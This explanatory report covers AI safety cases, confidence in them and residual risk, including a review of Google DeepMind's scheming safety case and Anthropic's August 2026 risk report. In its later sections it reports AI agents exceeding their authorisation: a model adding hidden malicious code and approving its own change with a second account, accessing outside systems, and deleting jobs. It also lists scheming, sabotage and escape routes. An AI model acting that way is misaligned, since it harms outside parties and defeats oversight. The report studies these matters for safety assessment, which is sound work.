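| Deductive | Whether the subclaims really entail the claim above them | There may be a source of delay that nobody listed |
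| Evidential | Small weaknesses in the evidence, especially ones that several items share | The same team ran and graded every drill |
| Interior | A step that is logically valid but may be unsound in this setting | No earlier attack did $1 billion of damage within seven days of detection, but AI-enabled attacks may work faster |
| Contextual | Outside conditions that the developer does not control | Attackers may change their methods after the case is finished |

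*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) treats residual doubts as one of three perspectives on an assurance case, alongside the support for the case and the challenges to it. It gives the example of a system that can tolerate two faults, whose designers have good reason to expect no more than two on any mission. A third fault is still possible. Rather than ignore that possibility, the designers should estimate how likely it is and what it would do, decide whether they can accept that, and record the decision in the case.

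Doubts are harder to assess when the danger is new. Suppose the developer accepts that its monitoring will sometimes detect a new kind of attack late. To assess that doubt, it has to estimate the harm from attacks nobody has seen. Barrett and colleagues think this is difficult to do convincingly. They suggest putting more emphasis on resilience and arguing that it would be sufficient, but they do not develop the idea. If the argument relied on the resilience of likely targets, the developer would need evidence about organizations it does not run, such as hospitals, banks and power companies.

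The aim of the three stages is indefeasible confidence. The people making a case reach it when they have supported the case so strongly, and dealt with credible doubts so thoroughly, that they are confident no remaining doubt would change the decision. They may still have doubts, provided they have identified them and judged them too minor to change it.

Whether anyone can reach this depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Read strictly, it requires that no decisive objection exists, which people might achieve but could never know they had. A looser reading requires only that competent critics searched hard and found nothing that would change the decision. People can achieve that, though a later discovery may still prove them wrong. Only the looser reading is useful for deciding when a case is finished.

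Bloomfield and Rushby say that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, what its hazards are and how engineers have dealt with them. They were writing mainly about conventional systems such as flight controls. Nobody understands a frontier model nearly that well, so indefeasible confidence in a broad claim about its behaviour looks unattainable for now. It is more plausible for a narrow claim about something simpler, such as whether a developer can cut off access to a model it hosts.

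### Seven components at 99.3% each

Suppose a developer wants to put a number on its confidence. The seven-day argument has seven components to assess: the strength of the evidence for each of the three subclaims, a side-claim about each body of evidence, and the side-claim that there is no delay. Barrett and colleagues calculated that overall confidence of 95% requires about 99.3% confidence in every one. The confidence figures can be multiplied:

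0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952

Or the doubts can be added, at 0.7% for each component:

1 − (7 × 0.007) = 0.951

Lower figures for the components give much lower overall confidence. When Barrett and colleagues assigned illustrative values between 60% and 90% to the seven components, multiplying them gave 17%. Adding up the doubts gave 150%, so that method could not guarantee any confidence.

This was a small fragment of a case. Multiplying the figures for an argument with 100 components at 99.3% confidence each gives only about 50% confidence overall. Reaching 95% would require about 99.95% for each component.

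Multiplying the confidences is correct if the components are independent, or if assessors judge them in order, assuming each time that the earlier ones are true. Adding the doubts requires neither condition, although Barrett and colleagues describe both methods as assuming independence. The sum is exact if no two components can fail together, and otherwise overstates the total doubt. Seven components at 99.3% each can therefore give an overall confidence anywhere from 95.1%, if no two can fail together, to 99.3%, if they either all hold or all fail, as might happen if they all depended on one overworked team.

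Both methods also assume that the argument needs every component. Engineers can sometimes avoid this dependence by building two separate arguments for the same claim. If each has a 10% chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. If half of each argument's 10% comes from an assumption they share, that chance is just over 5%, so adding the second argument cuts the risk only by about half.

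The calculation also assumes that the list of components is complete. Leaving one out raises the score, from 95.2% to 95.9% in this example, so a careless argument can score higher than a thorough one. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledged this in 2024, but replied that after a deletion the remaining steps would no longer entail the conclusion, so people would have to repair the argument and reassess it before calculating anything. They added that the absolute numbers meant little and were useful mainly for comparing arguments. In August 2025 they stopped recommending either method for general use, having developed others that take account of why subclaims support a claim.

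The figures for the components also need a source. Barrett and colleagues tried asking 50 copies of a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to play experts in various fields, compare estimates and revise them over up to five rounds. On 100 forecasting questions, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The panel then estimated a 67% chance that commercial incentives would discourage developers from shutting a model down, and this estimate varied by about six percentage points between runs. The estimate is therefore reproducible, but that is weak evidence that it is right, because copies of one model are likely to share mistakes. Success on public forecasting questions is also fairly weak evidence of skill at judging the components of a safety case.

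### Objections to quantified confidence

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA tested 12 published methods for calculating confidence in an assurance case by making small changes to the inventors' worked examples. Every method could produce implausible results. They also found that inventors usually supported a method with an example rather than an experiment or a study of past systems. They concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone used them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

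Bloomfield and Rushby suspect the methods failed because they combined checking whether an argument was sound with measuring how strong it was. Assurance 2.0 checks soundness first and calculates confidence only for arguments that pass. This is sensible, but in 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tried their approach on Graydon and Holloway's examples, and they have since replaced the calculations they were defending.

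Working engineers are mostly sceptical too. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, with an average of 16 years' experience in the field. Thirteen had a negative opinion of quantified confidence and one had a positive opinion. The other five had no opinion or were unclear. Several objections came up:

- People did not know what to do with a result. If a case scores 0.82, is that enough, and would 0.87 be?
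- Two competent assessors could enter very different numbers, with no way to tell whose were better.
- A regulator would ask how the company had arrived at "86% confidence", and the company might not be able to defend the mathematics.
- Managers may trust a number because engineering numbers are usually reliable. Some participants therefore thought that a baseless number was worse than none.

The sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts. Only two of the 19 respondents had used a quantitative method on a real system, so the survey is better evidence about why engineers avoid these methods than about how well they work. One of the two was the person with the positive view, who had found that experts gave useful answers when they started from an existing estimate and revised it.

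All 19 participants relied on some form of review, and 12 had used defeaters. Seventeen said that assessing confidence had helped their projects, but only six described using the results to support a decision to deploy a system. The reported benefits were the participants' own impressions, and Diemert and colleagues did not test whether the cases that inspired more confidence belonged to safer systems.

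In *Certus*, Diemert and Weber (2025) respond to some of the complaints with a language that lets assessors express confidence in deliberately vague words. The rules for combining those words are written out so that others can inspect them. This may make the results easier to interpret, but Diemert and Weber demonstrate the language with a worked example from the car industry, the kind of support that Graydon and Holloway found inadequate.

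The better reason to quantify confidence is that doing so improves the safety case, even if nobody trusts the final number. Barrett and colleagues found credible figures very hard to obtain but thought that trying to produce them led to better safety cases. In their example, overall confidence starts at 17%. Resolving the doubt about slow detection would raise it to 25%, while resolving the doubt about executives' willingness to shut the model down would raise it to 20%, so the first doubt deserves attention sooner. This ranking depends on invented inputs, but a team can vary them and see whether the order changes. The benefit is modest and doesn't justify publishing the 17% figure.

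### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way. Tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

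*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) examines the argument using Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. One of them, Bloomfield, is among the method's inventors. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the developer's likely bias.

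The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit about its structure and some of its own weaknesses, but found that it never defined "severe harm". Elsewhere, Google DeepMind described severe harms as incidents that significantly harm humanity, and said that society should decide where the threshold lies. But without even a provisional threshold, nobody can say what would make the claim false. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident.

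The claim also varied in strength. The abstract described the models as "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, while the diagram of the argument used the stronger wording that the model "could not" cause it, without stronger evidence.

The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. This scope affects criticality, which the case did not analyse, so the reviewers estimated it with the three ratings used for cars. Severity was high by the case's own terms, exposure could be high if staff across Google used the model, and it was uncertain how well people could control the outcome. The reviewers concluded that the case needed much more rigorous support than it had.

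Their most direct challenge was to the first part of the argument. Google DeepMind reasoned that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy, so a model under similar oversight could not either. The reviewers found two counterexamples:

- On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in Britain alone reached $2 billion or more.
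- On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

Nobody needed to hide anything in either incident. CrowdStrike is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. Google DeepMind's premise was about what people under ordinary oversight can cause, and CrowdStrike shows that it is false as stated. Google DeepMind could fairly answer that both incidents were accidents and that its case was about deliberate scheming. A narrower premise about deliberate sabotage might survive, but it would need its own evidence. The reviewers found that the original premise was supported by little more than a short comparison with human employees.

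The tests supported the second part better. The reviewers judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked the relevant abilities on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked them in real use.

Google DeepMind had listed several defeaters itself and said the case should still hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the risk from them or explain why that risk was acceptable. Under Assurance 2.0, these were still unresolved defeaters rather than residual doubts, so the reviewers did not try to assess confidence in the case as a whole. Two of them did try weighing the evidence formally. They found that this made them examine the evidence from different angles but that the outputs were not directly useful, much as defenders of quantification would predict.

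Google DeepMind's recorded part in the review was small. It clarified what it meant by the top claim before the work began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers understood that the company had deliberately worded the claim broadly because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. That helps explain the wording, but it also makes the argument depend heavily on oversight, which the case barely described.

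The seriousness of these flaws depends partly on the case's purpose. The reviewers could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which would be harsh for a research paper. The undefined harm and the false premise matter for either purpose, but some of the other complaints, such as departures from a notation that Google DeepMind had not promised to follow, are minor. None of the flaws shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers said that the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

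The doubts matter again when somebody else builds on the case. In their later trial with a fictional robotics company, Barrett and colleagues reused the case as one component of a larger safety case. They withdrew the inherited justification for relying on oversight and developed that part of the argument themselves. They concluded that companies building on frontier models would benefit from such component cases, but that developers do not currently supply them. Those companies take on any doubts about the model, usually without a list of them.

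## Residual risk: what it is and who accepts it

A company that relies on a safety case accepts both some doubt about the argument and whatever harm its safeguards fail to prevent. Residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it are in place, and both ISO/IEC Guide 51 and the medical-device standard ISO 14971 define it in nearly those words. It depends on how the safeguards operate, so if someone switches one off by mistake, the residual risk rises even though the system is the same.

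### Inherent, residual and marginal risk

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to suggest drug doses. In every million prescriptions, it suggests a dangerous dose 100 times. Pharmacists check the suggestions and catch 95 of the dangerous doses, so five reach patients.

| Term | Meaning | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | The risk before any measures to reduce it | 100 dangerous doses per million |
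| Residual risk | The risk left with the measures in place | 5 per million |
| Residual doubt | A known reason to doubt the case, which someone has accepted | The hospital measured the pharmacists' catch rate only on day shifts |
| Unidentified risk | A harm nobody has thought of, so no estimate includes it | Any example would stop being one once somebody wrote it down |
| Marginal risk | What the system adds to the risk that would exist without it | The old software let through 4 per million, so the new system adds 1 |

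When a safeguard works well, a small error in estimating how much it catches has a large effect on the residual risk. If the pharmacists catch 90% of dangerous doses instead of 95%, twice as many reach patients, so the doubt about night shifts could matter a great deal.

Marginal risk is the right measure for some decisions. If all the dangerous help a model offers is already available elsewhere, withholding the model protects almost nobody. But the measure becomes misleading when every developer relies on it. Suppose ten companies each offer a model that gives the same dangerous help. Removing one would leave nine, so each company can truthfully put its own marginal risk near zero, even though the ten together cause all of the risk.

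The comparison also assumes that the other models would exist anyway. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assesses both absolute and marginal risk, which Mowshowitz welcomes. But Anthropic also acknowledges there that it speeds up its competitors, who train on its models' outputs, pick up its research and attract investment because of its success. A marginal estimate that takes the competitors' models as given leaves out Anthropic's part in creating them.

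### A low estimate based on weak knowledge

Two systems can have the same estimated failure rate on very different evidence. Suppose one has failed 100 times in a million uses. Its rate is about one in 10,000, and chance could have moved that by only about 20% either way. The other system is new, and three experts put its failure rate at one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million. The middle estimate is again one in 10,000. But a buyer who thinks each expert equally likely to be right should average the three:

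(1/100 + 1/10,000 + 1/1,000,000) / 3 ≈ 1/297

On that evidence, the new system is about 34 times as likely as the old one to fail on its next use. Nearly all of the difference comes from the most pessimistic expert's estimate. If further testing showed that this expert was wrong, the average estimate would drop to about one in 20,000 without anyone changing the system.

A developer that publishes only its middle estimate of a risk hides how well the evidence supports that estimate. Anthropic's February rating for automated research was low but poorly supported, because it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

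### The risk owner

A risk owner is the person or organisation that has the authority to accept a residual risk and is accountable for doing so. Feakins and colleagues say the owner either accepts the risk or spends more on reducing it. Before the owner decides, developers try to eliminate each hazard. Where they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, and they document what they did about any remaining risk.

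Feakins and colleagues give the example of a frontier model that might help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The hazard arises because the training data include the relevant science, which they think developers cannot completely remove from such a large dataset. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to behave as people prefer. Because this method is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on human feedback also makes the model flatter its users more, and the risk owner may then accept this side effect.

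The order of work is sensible, but the example omits the hardest part, which is estimating how much weapons risk remains and deciding whether to accept it. Accepting a more flattering model does not settle whether the remaining weapons risk is acceptable. Feakins and colleagues do give figures for scheming. They report that OpenAI and Apollo Research cut it from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that the remainder might count as residual risk. But those percentages are rates of behaviour in tests. A risk owner would also need to know whether scheming is equally rare in real use, and how much harm it does there.

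A record of acceptance should let someone else check the decision later. At a minimum, it should include the remaining harm and its likelihood, the evidence that the safeguards work, the further measures the owner rejected and why, and who accepted the risk and when. It should also include what discoveries would reopen the decision. Engineers keep part of this in a hazard log, a running list of hazards and the actions taken on each. The conditions for reopening matter more than usual for an AI model because the model, its users and its safeguards may all change within months.

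The people exposed to a risk are often not the ones who accept it. In the hospital, managers accept the risk of a dangerous dose on behalf of patients. Accepting a risk for others can be reasonable. Airline passengers, for example, cannot inspect a jet engine, so they are better off with a competent regulator deciding for them. It is harder to defend when the risk owner also profits from the system and nobody represents the people exposed. Unlike patients, who can refuse a drug, people have no way to opt out of a pandemic that someone else started with a chatbot's help.

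Feakins and colleagues think regulators, users and developers should all have a say in how much residual risk to tolerate. In its August report, Anthropic instead weighs the benefits of its own work at the frontier, such as its safety research and its support for some legislation, against the risks, and concludes that continuing passes a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz accepts that several of the benefits are real but points out that Anthropic cannot be objective about this.

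### What ISO 14971 and the EU require

Medical-device makers have the most developed rules for accepting residual risk. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer sets its criteria for acceptable risk in advance and compares each residual risk with them. If a risk is still too high and there is no practical way to reduce it further, the manufacturer may go ahead only if evidence shows that the medical benefits outweigh it. The manufacturer then judges all the residual risks together, because many small risks can add up to a large one. It must tell users about significant residual risks and keep collecting information after the device goes on sale.

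The standard contains no numerical limit, so each manufacturer chooses its own criteria. If a manufacturer can't estimate how likely a harm is, it must list the possible consequences and use those to evaluate the risk, so it can't simply assume the probability is low.

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act borrows much of this for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this or by what standard, but since the duty falls on the provider, the provider will mostly be judging its own system.

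General-purpose models have separate rules. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks that come from those capabilities. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must:

- define measurable levels of risk in advance, mainly in terms of what a model can do;
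- leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards;
- proceed only if they find every identified systemic risk acceptable;
- explain that finding to the EU's AI Office, including the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- decide who within the company owns each risk.

The code comes closest to requiring a proper record of risk acceptance for frontier AI. But companies still set their own levels of acceptable risk, and the full record goes to the AI Office, so the people exposed to the risk may see only a summary.

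| Rules | Who must follow them | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Makers of medical devices, including AI devices | Voluntary, but regulators in Europe and the United States recognise it |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Postponed |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | In application since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026 |
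| Code of practice | Companies that sign it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | In use; companies that don't sign must show compliance with the Act in another way |

Article 9 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU negotiators agreed earlier that year to postpone it until December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Providers of general-purpose models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules for those models.

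The rules for general-purpose models may not cover all of a company's models. The Act's recitals exempt a model that its provider uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic uses a model called Model 2 internally and has no current plans to release it. If Model 2 helps to build later commercial models, it is debatable whether the exemption applies.

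Anthropic publishes its risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026, a week before the August report's coverage ends.

### How Anthropic divides the risk from misalignment

The August report covers risks from misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and its argument about misalignment is the most explicit. Anthropic calls a computation in a model misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution. This definition excludes honest mistakes. The constitution is Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave.

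The quantity Anthropic tries to assess is the expected catastrophic harm from such computations that nothing prevents, which is a residual risk. It first argues that little of this risk comes from routes it has not listed or from people who deliberately engineer misalignment. It divides the remainder by whether the misalignment is known, meaning that Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, appearing across many situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The risk from each kind is a product:

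risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated

Adding the products for the three kinds gives the total. Anthropic mostly argues about them in words:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Whether safeguards would mitigate the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist in a severe form | Somewhat likely |
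| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm from severe forms is low | Likely |

Mowshowitz objects that the formula is true by definition and of doubtful use because nobody can measure its terms. This does limit what the formula can prove, but it still helps critics locate a disagreement, because anyone who thinks the total is too low must think that at least one factor is too low or that something is missing from the sum.

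Multiplying the factors is less reassuring here because they share a weakness. Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. If that claim is false, hidden misalignment is more likely to exist, because tests could have missed it, and safeguards are less likely to stop it, because monitoring could miss it too. To use invented numbers, if the probability of hidden misalignment rises from 1% to 10% and the unmitigated share from 20% to 80%, the risk becomes 40 times as high. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the first claim did.

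Mowshowitz makes a related objection to the claim that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to mitigate unknown pervasive misalignment. Such misalignment would already have escaped the tests most likely to find it. Anyone estimating how well the safeguards would work should therefore assume that detection has already failed, and expect less of them.

The evidence for the first claim has also weakened. Anthropic relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write before they answer. It disclosed that training errors had exposed some of this reasoning to the process that rewards good answers, which could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. Anthropic estimates that this affected 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Claude Mythos 5. It had thought it had fixed almost all such leaks, but then it found more.

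### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low" in February. In August, it thought its arguments probably still supported that rating but chose "low" because its uncertainty had increased. The main reason was a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in late July, after the report's coverage date.

AISI asked models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It deliberately gave them internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, described in the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an agent tried to add hidden malicious code to an open-source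 project and used a second account to approve its own change. Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published the risk report.

Other incidents gave further reason for doubt. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while preparing material for METR, the company noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and found a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. In all four cases someone had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, so the cases are stronger evidence of poor containment than of bad intent. They are also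 evidence about Anthropic's ability to notice trouble, which several of its claims depend on.

Raising a risk rating on uncertainty alone can be correct, because the chance that a safety argument is wrong can matter far more than the small risk stated in its conclusion. If confidence in the argument falls from 99% to 95%, the chance that it is wrong rises fivefold, and the expected harm rises almost as much. Anthropic described its change in rating as "an abundance of caution", which understates the case for it, since anyone who becomes less sure of a safety argument should expect more harm.

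Mowshowitz rejects "very low" for a simpler reason. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts. The total is therefore at least "low" even without the new uncertainty. This seems right, unless Anthropic uses "low" more loosely for that part than for the total.

For automated research, Anthropic stated its reduced confidence separately from the risk rating. Axios quoted the company's explanation that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Stating confidence beside the rating is more informative than raising the rating without explanation, because readers can see whether the danger has grown or the evidence has become worse.

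### The gap in the biological safeguards

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that check conversations and block those that might help someone make a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on about 133 million exchanges with about 50,000 contractors who rate and write answers for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this gap as more serious than the rise in the misalignment rating, which got most of the press coverage.

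The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the failure looked the same as a working safeguard that had flagged nothing. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it used a newer model to review the transcripts it still had. Excluding deliberate safety testing, the review flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them.

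Anthropic also argued that a few exchanges would not help much with a biological weapon, since serious help would take weeks of repeated use. This argument offers limited reassurance, because the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each and had up to eleven months. But sustained misuse would have left many transcripts to find in the later review, so the probability that someone exploited this gap seems small. Anthropic was more concerned that similar gaps might exist elsewhere.

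The classifiers had already been off for these contractors for about nine months when Anthropic published its previous risk report in February. Because of this gap, Anthropic has since revised its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Whoever accepted the residual risk in February accepted more risk than the report stated, because the rating assumed a safeguard that was not running. A risk owner therefore needs evidence that each safeguard is running, as well as evidence that it is effective when it runs.

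### Limitations and missing threats

Anthropic lists four limitations of its misalignment argument:

- Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.
- Capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.
- Models might recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

Several claims would weaken at once if models had stronger covert capabilities or were better at recognizing tests. A sudden change with scale matters most for future models, and the report does not rate those models' own misalignment. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic concedes several objections in this way but leaves its conclusions unchanged. A list of limitations is useful to a risk owner only if it can affect the decision.

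The list of threats has attracted more criticism. Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, several of them involving sabotage. A model might undermine safety research, plant flaws in code or training data, escape or run unmonitored inside the company, or interfere with other AI developers or governments. Anthropic claims that routes not on the list add little risk.

Mowshowitz disagrees. Anthropic chose the eight routes and then worked out how to deal with each, so its success with them is poor evidence about a threat it did not foresee. That success would be better evidence if someone else had chosen the threats after the safeguards were in place. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes one threat the list may have omitted. A model that picked up an ambitious goal during use might pass it to other copies through shared notes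 or instructions, which tests before release could not observe. Redwood Research considers this quite unlikely with current models, but the most plausible way for them to become consistently hostile.

Restricting the analysis to deliberate harm also leaves out accidents. Anthropic disclosed an incident in which an employee gave an unmonitored agent an open-ended task on sensitive computers. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how staff found out. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm that. If the deletion was a mistake, it falls outside the definition of misalignment, however much damage a similar mistake might do.

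Perhaps the report's strangest omission is a separate rating for the risk of cyberattacks. The incident that raised the misalignment rating was an attack on outsiders' systems, and it does not fit neatly into any of the eight routes. Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which also lacks a rating, are two of the four risks that the EU's code of practice requires every signatory to assess. Anthropic may assess both in what it sends to the AI Office, but readers of the risk report cannot tell whether the company finds them acceptable.

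No list of threats can be complete, but Anthropic's is explicit enough for critics to find gaps in it. The company would have looked safer if it had kept quiet about the failures it disclosed. Mowshowitz was grateful for the report and took the disclosures as a moderately good sign about Anthropic, though he would be inclined to call the overall misalignment risk "medium".

### Ratings without numbers

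Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic has no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium". Without one, nobody can show that a rating is wrong, and a risk owner can't compare it with a limit.

Anthropic gives figures for the risk of a catastrophe caused by new kinds of biological weapon. According to Mowshowitz, it puts the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop one at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of between one in 200,000 and one in 500 per decade for each group. With ten such groups, the range would be about one in 20,000 to one in 50, which matches the overall range Mowshowitz reports.

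The top of that range, one in 50 per decade, is 400 times the bottom and equals about 0.2% per year. Anthropic observes that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks such a weapon could do at least ten times as much harm as COVID-19. At 0.2% per year, the expected damage would then be at least twice as large. These figures don't show how much of the danger a Claude model adds, but Anthropic's "low" rating for these weapons clearly does not mean that the stakes are minor. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release, and readers can debate this only because Anthropic published them.

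METR has reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the reviewers called their work relatively lightweight. They could therefore examine Anthropic's reasoning more easily than the facts behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

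The second review used far more private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automated research. Anthropic believed the speedup was smaller. Better measurements could settle this disagreement, but not one about what "low" means.

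## Known limitations and where they are disclosed

A rating such as "low" describes a system's overall risk, but users also need to know when the system is likely to fail. A known limitation is an identified condition in which they cannot rely on the system or on the evidence about it.

### Poor performance, unsuitable uses and missing evidence

Limitations come in three kinds. A system may perform badly in some conditions, people may use it for something its developer never intended, or nobody may have tested it enough to know how it performs.

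*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) documents three kinds of limitation in a small model that detects smiles in photographs. In tests on pictures of celebrities, the model performed poorly on older men. When it labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. The model was also unsuitable for detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the pictures had judged only whether a face looked as if it was smiling. Finally, evidence was missing on race and skin type, because the pictures had no labels for either and nobody could work out separate error rates.

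A user should respond differently to a known weakness, an unsuitable use and an untested condition. Someone sorting holiday photos with a smile detector can check the results for older men by hand. Someone who wants to detect emotions needs a different model, however accurate this one is at spotting smiles. Someone worried about accuracy across skin types has to collect more pictures and run the test. If a developer mixes these limitations in one list, readers may assume that the system works in conditions where it hasn't been tested.

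Missing evidence is easy to overlook because there is no bad result to report. By June 2026, the *Evaluation Cards* (2026) project had collected 101,955 published test results on 5,816 models, but the collection overrepresents English-language tests because its sources do. A hospital in Hanoi may well find that a model with excellent scores has almost no results in Vietnamese.

### What a usable statement contains

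"This model may make mistakes" is true of every model, so it cannot help anyone choose a model or decide which answers to check. A usable statement names the condition, describes the failure, gives a measured rate and tells the user what to do. Here are some examples for an imaginary system that reads prescriptions:

| Limitation | Boilerplate | Usable statement |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performance | "May make mistakes." | "It misread the dose on 60 of 2,000 handwritten prescriptions. Type in handwritten doses yourself." |
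| Unsuitable use | "Use responsibly." | "It checks doses against adult limits. Do not use it for children." |
| Missing evidence | "Results may vary." | "We tested it only in English and German. For other languages, check at least 300 prescriptions before relying on it." |

Only the first statement includes a failure rate. A developer may have no reason to measure performance in a use it advises against. It can't give a failure rate for an untested condition, but it can name the condition and say it has no measurement. The figure of 300 comes from the rule of three. If the system reads all 300 correctly, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about one in 100.

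Language models are known to guess when they do not know a fact. Evaluators can measure this by taking the questions a model did not answer correctly and counting how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

The share of a model's answers that are wrong depends on how much the model knows as well as on this guessing rate, and readers could easily mistake the rate for that share. Suppose one model can answer 90 of 100 questions and guesses on 60% of the rest. It gives 96 answers, of which six (about 6%) are wrong. Another guesses on only 10% of the questions it can't answer, but it can answer only 20, so it gives 28 answers, of which eight (about 29%) are wrong. A usable statement would therefore give both figures and describe the questions, since a customer's own questions may be much easier or harder.

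### Model cards, system cards and instructions for use

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document that accompanies a trained model. The card would state the model's intended uses, its out-of-scope uses, and the factors likely to affect its performance, such as the people in a picture, the camera and the lighting. It would also give results separately for each relevant group and note any groups missing from the test data. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the entry for out-of-scope uses.

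A model card describes a single version of a model. Mitchell and colleagues' other example was a program that scores how toxic an online comment is. Version 1 performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated such terms much more evenly. Anyone who read the card for one version while using the other would have been misled about how their version handled these terms, which was the problem the card was meant to reveal.

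Frontier developers now mostly publish system cards. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), "model card" is the older term and strictly refers to the model alone, but companies use both terms for much the same documents. A system card can hold far more evidence than Mitchell and colleagues' two-page format, but a customer with a narrow question, such as whether the model can read Vietnamese prescriptions, has to search for the relevant result and may not find one.

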